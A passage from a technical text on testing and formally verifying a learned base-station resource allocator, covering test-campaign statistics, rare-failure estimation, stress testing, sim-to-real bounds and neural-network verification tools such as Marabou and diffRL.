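The plot should include a second line for the safety requirement, because the learned controller can beat the baseline and still fail R3. Suppose it meets R3 up to a delay of 220 milliseconds and beats the baseline up to 300. The envelope ends at 200 milliseconds, which leaves a margin of only 20, and one lost report would add 100 milliseconds to the delay. The operator would then need faster reporting, a controller trained for longer delays, or a fallback that takes over as soon as a report is late.

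## Running the test campaign and reading its results

Testers run a campaign to measure how often the controller fails and to find out what makes it fail. Measuring the failure rate requires conditions in the proportions expected in service, while finding causes requires the worst conditions testers can construct. If they mix the two kinds of run, the resulting percentage measures neither the failure rate in service nor the rate under the worst conditions.

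### The order of work

Engineers first freeze the controller by saving an exact copy of the trained weights, the estimator, any code that corrects allocations and all the settings. Changing any of these creates a new version, and its count of successful episodes starts from zero.

The team then writes down the pass criteria before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, if the only failure happens during a simulated radio fault, the team may decide that radio faults were never in scope. Next, the team chooses scenarios from the operating envelope and runs the learned controller and the baseline on the same random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the simulator's whole sequence of random draws, so both controllers receive the same calls at the same times.

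Sharing seeds makes the comparison more precise because

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

Suppose the average emergency wait varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds under each controller, mostly because some episodes are busier. With separate seeds, the difference between the controllers has a standard deviation of 14.1 milliseconds. If shared seeds give a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation drops to 4.5 milliseconds, and a tenth as many episodes give the same precision. Sharing seeds works only if arrivals, channel changes and faults each have their own random sequence. With a single sequence, one extra draw under one controller would change every later call.

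When comparing failures, the informative episodes are those in which only one controller fails. Suppose that in 30,000 episodes both fail twice, the baseline alone fails nine times and the learned controller alone fails once. If the two controllers were equally likely to fail, a split at least this favourable to the learned controller would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The learned controller therefore probably fails less often. But its three failures in 30,000 episodes are too many to demonstrate R3, the requirement that emergency data be late in at most one episode in 10,000.

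The search for failures comes last, and each failure leads to a repair, a new version and another rate test on new seeds. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) automated a similar cycle for a cart that balances a pole and for a small drone. Their program trains a controller on a set of scenarios, verifies it on newly drawn ones, adds those that cause failures to the training set and repeats. It also enlarges the region of starting states in stages, and outputs the controller with the region in which it passed. The base station's operator could likewise raise the emergency load in steps to find where R3 stops holding.

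### Conditions that training never varied

Tests under the training conditions mostly repeat situations from the controller's training. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned policy for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Its reported success rate was 90.11 per cent on dry asphalt from a single starting state.

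The campaign consisted of 1,152 simulated trials, one for each combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, twelve pairs of switching thresholds, day or night, and three lengths of run after the turn. A trial passed only if the car turned to within 10 degrees of 180 and had stopped spinning and sliding when the policy handed back control. Only 195 trials (16.9 per cent) passed.

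That figure is a share of a designed grid, in which fog is as common as clear weather, so it doesn't estimate the success rate on real roads. The switching thresholds, such as the reverse speed at which the policy starts to steer, are the policy's own settings. Six of the twelve pairs never produced a pass, so much of the drop came from running the policy with settings it had not learned. But even the best pair passed only 56.2 per cent of the time.

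No trial in the study passed when the turn began half a second after the simulator placed the car, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Starting every base-station episode with empty queues could also mislead testers, but by making the controller look better than it is. Day and night trials gave nearly identical results, as they should when only the lighting changes, which was a useful check on the test equipment. At the base station, the order in which the simulator lists the phones should also make almost no difference.

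The results also depended on the pass criterion. One pair of thresholds scored best on the test software's built-in measure, with 54.2 per cent success, but that measure included heading changes after the policy had handed back control. Under the stricter test, no trial with that pair completed the turn. Testers should therefore score R3 from the waiting time of every piece of emergency data, regardless of what the training reward measured.

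Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose their test conditions by starting with each physical failure, identifying the control decision that could cause it, and then finding the condition that makes that decision likely. For the callers behind the building, data could arrive late if the controller allocates too few blocks, which is likely when a channel report overstates capacity.

A full grid of conditions soon becomes too large to measure rates at every point. Six conditions at five levels each make 15,625 combinations, and testing R3 properly in each one would take about 15 years on a simulator that runs 600 times faster than real time. Testers can instead run a few episodes at each point to look for failures, and reserve the large samples for a short list of traffic patterns.

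### Why queues need long tests

A short test can miss a growing queue, as in the earlier hospital example, especially when arrivals vary randomly. Suppose video data arrive at an average of 1,085 kilobits per period and the controller allocates enough capacity to send 1,080. The queue grows by an average of 5 kilobits per period, but arrivals vary with a standard deviation of 300 kilobits. The growth is proportional to time, while the random variation increases only with the square root of time.

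| Length of run | Average growth | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 megabits | 7 megabits |
| 10 minutes | 30 megabits | 23 megabits |
| 1 hour | 180 megabits | 57 megabits |

After a minute, a tester could easily mistake the growth for chance, but after an hour it is more than three times the typical random variation.

Queues also take longer to reach their normal length as load rises. In the single-server model used earlier, with service rate $\mu$ and load $\rho$ (the arrival rate divided by the service rate), the effect of the starting queue fades over a time of roughly

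$$\frac{1}{\mu\,(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2}.$$

| Load | Average jobs present | Fading time if a job takes 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.12 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 3.8 seconds |
| 99% | 99 | 6.6 minutes |

At 99 per cent load, a queue that starts empty is still filling for most of a ten-minute episode, so the average wait is too low. Testers can start from queues saved in a longer run, or run the simulator for a while before scoring.

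Test episodes need to run long enough after a surge for the backlog to clear. Traffic at 120 per cent of capacity for 30 seconds leaves a backlog worth six seconds of full service. If the load then falls to 95 per cent, the spare 5 per cent of capacity takes two minutes to clear it. At 99 per cent, clearing it takes ten minutes. A second surge during that time is a much harder test than the first, and a campaign with one surge per episode would miss it.

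Equipment failures have a similar effect. If one of ten servers running at 85 per cent load fails, the other nine run at 94 per cent. If two fail, the remaining eight receive 106 per cent of the work they can handle, so the total backlog grows under any controller. Testers can still check which users the controller protects and how quickly the queues recover after the repair.

### Learned and classical rules on the QGym networks

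Chen and colleagues used QGym, the queueing simulator introduced earlier, to make the broadest comparison of learned controllers with classical rules. Their 20 test cases included small textbook networks, a call centre with changing demand, a data switch, a hospital with 497 beds, and "re-entrant" factory lines, whose jobs return to the same machine several times.

Of the classical rules, the cμ-rule sends a server to the jobs with the highest product of waiting cost and service rate. MaxWeight multiplies that product by queue length, so a neglected queue gains priority as it grows. The learned controllers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The change to plain PPO mentioned earlier stopped the policy from sending a server to an empty queue.

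The table gives the average total queue length in six of the cases.

| Network | Best classical rule | Plain PPO | Modified PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross (three queues, two servers) | 15.3 | 8,600 | 15.4 |
| Factory line, 5 stages | 49.8 | 27,000 | 38.7 |
| Factory line, 10 stages | 80.1 | 160,000 | 83.1 |
| Factory line, 5 stages, more variable service | 68.9 | 48,000 | 81.8 |
| Call centre | 15.2 | 12,000 | 16.8 |
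| Hospital | 440 | 24,000 | 23,000 |

The 77 per cent win rate reported for modified PPO counts its comparison with each classical rule separately. An operator would compare it with the best available rule, and modified PPO had shorter queues than that rule in only four of the 20 cases. In two of those four, the difference was within the margin of error. In all six factory lines with more variable service times, at least one classical rule did better than modified PPO. These results contradict Chen and colleagues' claim that its advantage grows when service times are more variable.

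The hospital result is the most serious. After five million training steps, modified PPO left queues about 50 times as long as the best classical rules did. The average queue length of 23,000 is hard to interpret, because the average for a growing queue depends mainly on how long the test ran. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of simulated experience that reinforcement learning needs in large networks.

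Later methods reduce that need. In *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control*, Che, Dong and Namkoong (2024) smooth the simulator's sudden events so that software can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the queues. They report needing 50 to 1,000 times less simulated experience than earlier reinforcement learning methods.

In *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026) use a simpler approach. Their program changes the policy's weights at random, simulates the result and moves the weights in that direction if the average cost falls. The better of their two versions changes each group of weights separately. They tested it on four queueing networks in QGym, mostly at 90 per cent load.

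| Network | Best classical rule | PPO | Random changes by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criss-cross | 17.0 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
| N-model (two queues, two servers) | 44.4 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Factory line, 9 stages | 71.3 | 71.1 | 69.3 |
| Factory line, 5 stages, more variable service | 69.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |

Wang and colleagues' new method beat the classical rules by a modest 3 to 11 per cent on three networks, and the differences on the N-model are within the margin of error. They did not test it on the hospital. The figures are for the best version saved during training, whereas a safety campaign would choose the version first and then measure it on new runs. They also prove that average queues stay finite if a classical rule takes over whenever the total queue is too long. They left this takeover out of the experiments because the policies already appeared stable, so the proof does not cover the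 reported results.

These results make a learned controller plausible for a small allocator such as the base station's. They also show why the baseline should be the best classical rule available, since beating a weak rule proves little.

### How many clean runs are enough

If each episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ episodes with no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

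$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred clean episodes therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the operator needs 29,956 clean ten-minute episodes, or 208 days of simulated time, which takes about eight hours to run at 600 times real time. Similarly, Curcio and colleagues conclude that the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit, at a chosen confidence, if random sampling ends without a counterexample.

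A test plan can permit failures if it fixes the number in advance. The same claim then needs about 47,400 episodes with one permitted failure and about 63,000 with two.

Passing is also difficult for a controller that only just meets the requirement.

| True failure rate | Chance of 29,956 clean episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

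A controller twice as good as R3 requires would fail the test more than three times out of four. A larger campaign that allows some failures makes it easier for such a controller to pass, without relaxing the limit on unsafe ones.

The arithmetic is valid only if the episodes are independent. Two weeks of recordings contain 2,016 ten-minute episodes, and replaying them 15 times produces about 30,000 runs but not 30,000 independent samples of traffic. The replays won't include a pile-up unless the recordings do.

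R3 applies under every traffic pattern in the envelope, so each pattern on the list needs its own 29,956 clean episodes. A long list doesn't require a stricter confidence level, because a controller that is unsafe under one pattern has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for that pattern. Testing many versions, however, raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. If a team tries 20 unsafe versions and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The test report should therefore list every version tried, including those that failed.

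### A Bayesian approval rule

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, propose a rule for updating the approval decision after every run. They tested 12 versions of learned controllers on a simplified landing task. A landing counted as safe only if the craft's position, speed, angle and leg contact were all within limits, and the required success rate was 95 per cent.

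The rule begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown success rate $p$ before any testing. Jiang and Yang treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $S$ safe and $F$ unsafe landings, the distribution becomes

$$p\mid\text{data}\sim\operatorname{Beta}(1+S,\;1+F),\qquad q=\Pr(p\ge 0.95\mid\text{data}).$$

The rule approves the controller if $q$ is at least 0.95 and rejects it if $q$ is at most 0.05. Otherwise testing continues. No decision comes before 30 runs, and testing stops at 100.

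It rejected nine versions within 32 runs, approved one and left two undecided. One of the undecided controllers landed safely in a reported 95.7 per cent of runs, enough to pass if the tester looked only at the success rate, but its approval probability was 0.57. The approved controller reportedly passed at run 74, which is inconsistent with the stated rule. That rule would approve a controller at run 58 if it had no failures, and at run 92 or later if it had one.

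Checking after every run also gives a weak controller more than one chance to pass. A controller with a true success rate of exactly 95 per cent could pass at run 58, or have one early failure and pass at run 92. Its total chance of passing in one of these two ways is about 8 per cent. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they did not measure how often their rule approves inadequate controllers over repeated campaigns.

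The separation of training from approval and the option to keep testing when the evidence is unclear both carry over to allocators, but the numbers have to change. With the same prior, R3 requires 29,955 clean episodes, only one fewer than the classical calculation. The rejection rule would also need changing, because $q$ starts near 0.0001 for such a strict requirement. After 30 clean episodes, $q$ would still be only 0.003, so the rule would reject a perfect controller. The minimum number of episodes before rejection would have to be more than 500.

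A more favourable prior would reduce the number of runs, but the operator would have to justify it. Good results from an earlier version are weak support, because retraining can change how a network behaves in rare conditions. Episodes are also harder to make independent than landings, because a queue left by one ten-minute episode is still there at the start of the next.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

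When failures are very rare, nearly all plain simulation runs end without one. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the change.

Take a single queue with one job in it and a load of 0.5. A departure is twice as likely as an arrival, so the next event is an arrival with probability 1/3 and a departure with probability 2/3. The chance that the queue reaches 20 jobs before it empties is

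$$\frac{2-1}{2^{20}-1}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}575}.$$

Plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10 per cent. If the tester swaps the arrival and departure rates, the queue tends to grow, and about half the runs reach 20. The tester must then weight each of these runs by the probability of its sequence of events under the true rates divided by its probability under the swapped rates.

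Every arrival multiplies the weight by 1/2 and every departure multiplies it by 2. Going from 1 job to 20 takes exactly 19 more arrivals than departures, so every successful run has a weight of $1/2^{19}$, whatever route it took. If 52 runs out of 100 reach 20, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.52}{2^{19}}\approx 9.9\times10^{-7},$$

compared with a true value of $9.5\times10^{-7}$. About 100 runs are enough for the 10 per cent error.

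This queue is an unusually convenient case. A poor choice of altered rates can make the estimate worse than plain simulation. If the tester makes 90 per cent of events arrivals, nearly every run reaches 20, but a typical run has about two departures on the way up and a weight of $4\times10^{-8}$, a twenty-fifth of the true probability. Most of the true probability comes from slower routes with many departures, which the altered simulator almost never produces. The variance is infinite, and a small batch of runs will usually make the failure look much rarer than it is. Testers should try the method on a case with a known answer and check whether a few very large weights dominate the result.

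Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event without changing the simulator's probabilities. The tester saves the simulator's state whenever the queue first reaches 5 jobs, restarts many copies from there, saves those that reach 10, and repeats at 15. Each stage succeeds about once in 32 attempts, and multiplying the success fractions of the four stages gives the estimate. This takes about 50,000 short runs, many more than the ideal importance sampling but about 2,000 times fewer than plain simulation. For the base station, each saved state must include the queues, the channel conditions, the reports still in transit and any memory in the controller.

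### Searching for failures

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the simulated environment and tries to make the controller fail. At each step it chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a burst of calls or a lost report. Among the sequences that cause a failure, it looks for the most probable one by maximising

$$\sum_t \log \Pr(x_t\mid \text{past}).$$

Reinforcement learning can do this search too, with a penalty that shrinks as a run gets closer to failure. Suppose each report has an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost, and losing three in a row makes emergency data late. The probability of losing three in a row is one in a million. If a surge with probability one in 1,000 plus a single lost report has the same effect, that combination has a probability of one in 100,000. The search should therefore rank it higher, and engineers would probably repair it first.

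An adversarial workload uses the worst traffic the envelope permits, however unlikely. It can reveal errors in the requirements as well as in the controller. For example, the base station's envelope limits emergency traffic to an average of 240 kilobits per period over any one second, so 2,400 kilobits can arrive in one period if none arrive in the other nine. Over a poor channel, all 30 blocks together carry 600 kilobits per period, so the burst takes at least 400 milliseconds to clear, but R3 allows only 300. No controller can meet R3 within this envelope, so the operator must add a limit on traffic in a single period before the campaign begins.

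Failures found by search don't give a failure rate, because the test conditions were selected to find failures. Fifty failures in 1,000 searched runs could all be variations on one event that happens once a century. If engineers know how often that event occurs in service, they can calculate its contribution to the failure rate, which gives a lower limit on the total rate. The search can't provide an upper limit, because it may have missed other failures.

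Chandra Shekar and colleagues measured what a search can miss. Their search started at the extremes of each condition and then concentrated on the boundary between passing and failing. It used 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 passes. It missed two threshold pairs where passes were rare, although it sampled 36 trials of one and 32 of the other. A small pocket of failures inside a mostly safe region would be just as easy to miss.

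Engineers should turn each failure into a permanent regression test and run it on every later version. They should exclude these tests from the failure rate, since a controller repaired for a particular case will pass it.

### From simulated runs to the live station

All these rates describe the simulator. Let $F$ be a failed episode, and let $d$ be the total variation distance between live and simulated episodes, the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event:

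$$d=\sup_A\left|\Pr_{\text{live}}(A)-\Pr_{\text{sim}}(A)\right|.$$

Failure is one such event, so

$$\Pr_{\text{live}}(F)\le\Pr_{\text{sim}}(F)+d.$$

Suppose the simulated failure rate is at most 0.0001 and the simulator's error $d$ is 0.01. The live rate could then be as high as 0.0101, or about 530 failed episodes a year at one station instead of five. Nearly all of that bound comes from $d$, so running ten times as many simulated episodes without a failure would lower it only to 0.01001.

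The distance $d$ between real and simulated episodes can easily reach 0.01. It is at least that large if, for example, the emergency queue passes some level in 4 per cent of real episodes and 3 per cent of simulated ones. Because $d$ covers whole episodes, small errors can build up over 6,000 decisions. To keep $d$ below 0.0001 by limiting the error in each period separately, the operator would have to hold each error to about one in 60 million.

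The bound is a worst case, since it assumes that all of the simulator's errors hide failures. An error in the simulated sensor traffic, for example, may hardly affect emergency calls. The J-turn study shows how much accuracy can vary within one simulator. In two turns with a real car, the heading changed by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. But the real car rolled 8 to 11 times as much as the simulated one, and the simulator produced sideways forces that no tyre could generate on asphalt. Chandra Shekar and colleagues concluded that the simulator was reliable for headings but not for forces.

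The operator could make a similar argument for emergency waits alone, but would have to show that the simulator's error in the probability of a late wait is well below one in 10,000. The distance in the bound is for episodes run by the learned controller, but before release the only live recordings come from the baseline and other approved rules.

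## Verifying properties of the trained network

A trained network is a fixed formula, so some questions about it can be answered definitively without a simulator. One such question is whether any report could lead the network to give the emergency slice fewer than six blocks. Testers could run 30,000 ten-minute episodes without seeing this happen, but those episodes contain only 180 million decisions, far fewer than the possible combinations of queue lengths and channel readings. Formal verification covers every input in a stated range. It either proves that no input breaks the requirement or produces a counterexample, an input that does.

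*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes a verification query as a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The output condition describes the failure, such as "fewer than six blocks". If the solver finds an input that meets both conditions, the requirement fails. If it shows that no such input exists, the requirement holds for every input that meets the input condition. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

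### Three ways to solve one query

Consider a network much smaller than any real controller. Its only input is the reported emergency queue $q$, in hundreds of kilobits, from 0 to 6. Its output $y$ is the number of emergency blocks:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,q-2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,q-4),\qquad y=6+3h_1-4h_2.$$

The function $\max(0,z)$ is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It outputs 0 (is "off") when $z$ is negative and outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive. The query is whether any $q$ from 0 to 6 gives a $y$ below 6.

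Satisfiability solvers such as Marabou split the problem into cases, each of which fixes whether every ReLU is on or off. Within each case, the network is a linear formula.

| Reported queue | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Off | Off | 6 |
| 2 to 4 | On | Off | $3q$, rising from 6 to 12 |
| 4 to 6 | On | On | $16-q$, falling from 12 to 10 |

The remaining combination is impossible because it would need a queue both below 2 and above 4. Every possible case gives at least 6 blocks, so the requirement holds. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations, so practical solvers depend on ruling out large groups of them early.

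Mixed-integer programming turns the query into an optimisation problem. For each ReLU, the program adds a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1. The first ReLU's input lies between −2 and 4, so its constraints are

$$h_1\ge 0,\qquad h_1\ge q-2,\qquad h_1\le 4b,\qquad h_1\le q-2+2(1-b).$$

These constraints force $h_1=q-2$ when $b=1$ and $h_1=0$ when $b=0$. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi then finds the smallest possible $y$, which is 6.

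Branch-and-bound solvers such as Alpha-Beta-CROWN use fast methods to bound the output and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. The simplest bounds treat the two ReLUs as if they varied independently.

| Reported queue | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lower bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −2 |
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
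| 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 7 |

The first bound is far too low because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which occurs when the queue is empty, with the largest $h_2$, which occurs when it is full. After two splits, every piece has a bound of at least 6, which completes the proof.

These methods are practical for networking controllers because, unlike networks that read raw images, the controllers are small and their inputs are quantities that engineers understand. Eliyahu and colleagues list 48 neurons for Aurora and 384 for Pensieve. With inputs such as delay and queue length, an engineer can write down what the output should be.

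### Checking several decisions in a row

whiRL, the tool that Eliyahu and colleagues built on Marabou, checks sequences of decisions by joining copies of the network. The second copy's inputs must be ones that could follow the first copy's decision. If a controller receives the last ten measurements, for example, nine of them must reappear at the next step.

When the real system is too complicated to describe exactly, the rules for what can happen next are made loose enough to allow every possible sequence and perhaps some impossible ones. A proof under these rules still holds for the real system, but a counterexample may be impossible in practice, so an engineer has to check it. The worst-case computation for a network of $n$ neurons also grows, from $2^n$ for one decision to $2^{tn}$ for $t$ decisions.

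whiRL follows a fixed number of steps from a starting state. This can expose a violation but can't rule out a later one. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, filled that gap in whiRL 2.0 with a method called *k*-induction. They wanted to prove that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. The solver looks for $k$ consecutive decisions, starting from any situation, in which Aurora never does so. If it finds none, no longer run of such decisions can exist, because the longer run would contain one of length $k$.

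The proof succeeded at $k=2$ within seconds, so Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two decisions under those conditions. The proof that Aurora eventually lowers its rate in poor conditions needed $k=5$ and took about four and a half hours. Here, "poor" means that packets leave the sender at least twice as fast as they reach the receiver while delay stays close to its minimum, as on a link that drops packets instead of queueing them. The proof doesn't cover ordinary congestion, where delay also rises.

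Aurora failed a stricter requirement, because it could lower its rate in a single step even in excellent conditions. Earlier verification with whiRL had found the same. Amir and colleagues used repeated queries to calculate an upper limit on the drop. They also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward and found that the copies responded to packet loss differently, which the reward alone would not have shown. Whether a copy wrongly held or raised its rate depended, for some, on how much the measured loss varied over recent steps and, for others, on the level of loss.

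The most useful result for allocators concerns DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a cluster with 10 processors and 10 units of memory. At each decision, it either starts one of five queued jobs or waits. Eliyahu and colleagues verified that it never prefers to wait when the cluster is empty and the queue contains small jobs. They also checked whether it always waits when the cluster is full, and found that it sometimes tried to start a job.

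Amir and colleagues then proved in a few seconds that DeepRM ranked starting the second job above waiting whenever the queue contained five identical jobs, whatever resources were free. It had passed the first check because it never waited in such cases, even when waiting was the only sensible choice, so its failures on a full cluster were its normal behaviour. Checking a requirement together with its opposite, as here, is a quick way to catch a controller that passes without using the relevant input.

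Both studies used versions of the controllers that suited the solvers, so the findings may not apply to the original systems. The tools require a network that always gives the same output for the same input, has no memory and uses ReLUs or similar functions. An operator who wants to verify the base station's controller should therefore avoid a recurrent network and instead include recent reports and allocations in the controller's input.

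### Rewarding a controller for being provable

A solver that only returns "holds" or "fails" is of little help during training, because it returns "fails" for both an almost-safe controller and a very unsafe one. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) replaced this answer with a score. They later renamed the system *Canopy*, which is also the title of its project page.

Canopy starts from Orca, a learned congestion controller that adjusts a hand-written one. The hand-written controller sets the congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data a sender may have in the network. Orca multiplies this window by a factor between a quarter and four. On one test link, random errors of up to 5 per cent in the delay measurement caused Orca to leave much of the capacity unused.

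At each training step, Canopy takes a range of possible delays and calculates an interval that must contain every resulting output, much as branch-and-bound solvers do. The score is the fraction of that interval that meets the requirement. In the small network above, the rough calculation for queues from 0 to 6 gives outputs between −2 and 18. Outputs of 6 or more meet the requirement and make up 12 of those 20 units, so the score would be 0.6 even though the network's actual outputs always meet the requirement. Splitting the input range into pieces gives a more accurate score but takes longer. Yang and colleagues used five pieces in training and 50 in evaluation.

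The training reward is a weighted average of Orca's usual reward and the score, with a weight of one quarter on the score in the main experiments. Yang and colleagues trained one version never to enlarge the window when delay is persistently high, or shrink it when delay is persistently low. They trained another to change the window by at most 1 per cent in response to a 5 per cent error in measured delay. They could prove that 44 to 70 per cent of the second version's decisions satisfied its property, compared with under 5 per cent of Orca's. On links with large buffers, the first version's 95th-percentile delay was 29 to 78 per cent lower than Orca's.

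This is good evidence that training can make a network easier to prove things about, but many decisions remained unproved, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not produce a proof for all inputs. Some of the unproved decisions may be safe, since the intervals overestimate the range of the network's possible outputs. But each proof varied only the delay and held the other inputs at the values measured at that moment. An operator using this approach would still need to check the finished controller separately over its full range of operating conditions.

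### Comparing two copies of the same controller

The small network allocates 12 blocks to a queue of 400 kilobits but only 10 to a queue of 600 kilobits. Both allocations satisfy the six-block minimum, so checking each output against that minimum would not reveal the fault. To find it, the solver has to compare the network's outputs for two related inputs.

Zangooei and colleagues built diffRL to do this. They criticise earlier tools for checking properties only around chosen inputs, which covers little of the input space and requires someone to guess which inputs will cause problems. The criticism is a little too broad, since the DeepRM proof covered every level of free resources. But the engineer had chosen in advance which two outputs that proof would compare, whereas diffRL lets both the starting input and the controller's output for it vary.

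Let $\pi(x)$ be the controller's decision for input $x$, and let $s$ be a change to that input. A property has the form

$$f\big(\pi(x),\,\pi(x+s)\big)\le d\qquad\text{for all }x\in X\text{ and all }l_i\le s_i\le u_i,$$

where $X$ is the range of inputs, $l_i$ and $u_i$ limit the change to input $i$, $f$ measures the difference between the two decisions, and $d$ is the tolerance.

For robustness, every input may move up or down by at most $\epsilon$, and $f(y,z)=|y-z|$. For monotonicity, only one input changes, increasing by at most $\epsilon_i$. If the decision should rise with that input, $f(y,z)=y-z$, which penalises only falls in the decision. Zangooei and colleagues' general definition has $z-y$ instead, which would penalise rises, but their analysis of Aurora has the correct sign. An engineer who copied the general formula could prove the opposite of the intended requirement.

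Two monotonicity properties were checked for CMARS, the slice allocator. More demand from other slices should not increase a slice's allocation, and a worse channel should not reduce it. The second property matters for callers with a poor channel, such as those behind a building.

CMARS has one output neuron for each possible allocation and picks the allocation whose neuron has the highest value. Solvers handle this choice poorly when they aren't told in advance which neuron that is. diffRL therefore runs a separate query for each forbidden pair of decisions. For example, one query might check whether any permitted input makes the first copy choose 20 blocks while a slightly worse channel makes the second copy choose 4. Splitting the check this way adds no approximation, and the property holds only if the solvers rule out every such pair.

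With $M$ possible decisions, there are $M-j$ pairs in which the allocation falls by exactly $j$. If the property forbids falls of $d$ or more, the number of queries is

$$\sum_{j=d}^{M-1}(M-j)=\frac{(M-d)(M-d+1)}{2}.$$

For $M=15$ and $d=8$ this gives 28, and for $M=30$ and $d=16$ it gives 105. Robustness forbids changes in both directions, so it needs twice as many. Strictly, the condition $f\le d$ permits a change of exactly $d$, but diffRL's queries forbid it. With six video bitrates and $d=3$, Zangooei and colleagues list six forbidden pairs, including those exactly three levels apart.

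These tolerances are very loose for an emergency service. At $d=16$, a controller would pass the channel property even if a slight deterioration in the channel cut the emergency allocation by 15 blocks. Ruling out every change in the wrong direction would take 435 queries for $M=30$. With Zangooei and colleagues' limit of ten minutes per query, one solver running them in sequence would need at most about three days, which is acceptable for a safety requirement. However, this stricter check might leave more queries undecided.

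### From 3 blocks to 29

The most striking counterexample came from a CMARS network with 30 possible decisions. With little traffic, few active devices and no recent breaches of service agreements, the network allocated 3 units to a slice. When the inputs changed by no more than 0.001, it allocated 29.

CMARS scales each input to between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.001 is a thousandth of the full range. If an input measured queue length on a scale up to 1,000 kilobits, the change would be 1 kilobit. The base station's operating envelope allows queue reports to be wrong by 10 per cent, which is 24 kilobits for a queue of 240. Ordinary measurement noise could therefore switch the allocation back and forth between decisions. Because CMARS serves the slices in turn, a slice that takes 29 of 30 blocks leaves one for the slices after it. This may do no harm in a quiet period, but if an emergency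 call began at that moment, its slice could have almost no capacity.

Such jumps are possible because the network gives each allocation its own score, and its structure doesn't force neighbouring allocations to have similar scores. If allocations of 3 and 29 units are nearly tied for first place, a tiny change can reverse their order. Jumps can also happen without a near tie. In a 15-decision network with queues about half full, a small change moved the allocation from 9 units to 1, and the score for 9 dropped from 0.705 to −0.018.

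The network that jumped to 29 was one of the two that satisfied the properties most often. A high share of proved queries is therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst violation is. A simulated campaign might never encounter this input. It might also encounter it without any harm and record nothing, because its testers score late data and not sudden changes.

The value of $\epsilon$ should come from measured errors and can differ between inputs. For the base station, queue lengths need an allowance of 10 per cent. Channel quality needs different treatment because true capacity may be only a third of the reported figure, and a good controller would not ignore so large a difference. For this input, it is better to set a requirement on a single decision. If the report shows 240 kilobits waiting over a clear channel, the solver should prove that the network still allocates the 12 blocks that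 would be needed if the channel were actually poor.

Zangooei and colleagues also compared how well the solvers coped.

| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| CMARS, two hidden layers | Only mixed-integer programming decided every query |
| CMARS, three hidden layers, 15 decisions | Marabou found up to 30 per cent more violations than mixed-integer programming |
| CMARS, three hidden layers, 30 decisions | Alpha-Beta-CROWN decided every query |
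| Aurora, full input range | Only mixed-integer programming reached an answer |

On about 60 per cent of the decided queries for the larger of two Pensieve networks, only one of the two usable solvers succeeded. Running several solvers takes little effort once the queries exist, and a valid proof or counterexample from any of them settles the query.

Network size also made a large difference. Cutting Pensieve from about 103,000 weights to 27,000 reduced the number of undecided queries by around 45 per cent, while the two versions earned nearly the same reward throughout training. A developer who plans to verify a controller should therefore look for the smallest network that performs well. Adding a layer to the 15-decision CMARS network increased both violations and undecided queries.

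Longer training did not guarantee improvement. Violations of one Pensieve property, that a faster connection shouldn't lower the bitrate, became less common during training. But some queries that the solvers had proved safe at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) had counterexamples at a later one. A proof applies only to the exact weights that were checked, so the safety case should identify them.

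### What a proof leaves open

A controller that always outputs the same allocation satisfies both robustness and monotonicity. Zangooei and colleagues reply that these properties are safety checks for a controller that already earns a good reward, not measures of how well it works. That is reasonable, but DeepRM shows that a controller can ignore an important input in one region and still appear to work well elsewhere. The operator can add requirements that a constant controller cannot meet together, such as allocating at least 12 emergency blocks when the emergency queue holds 240 kilobits and no more than 10 when it is empty.

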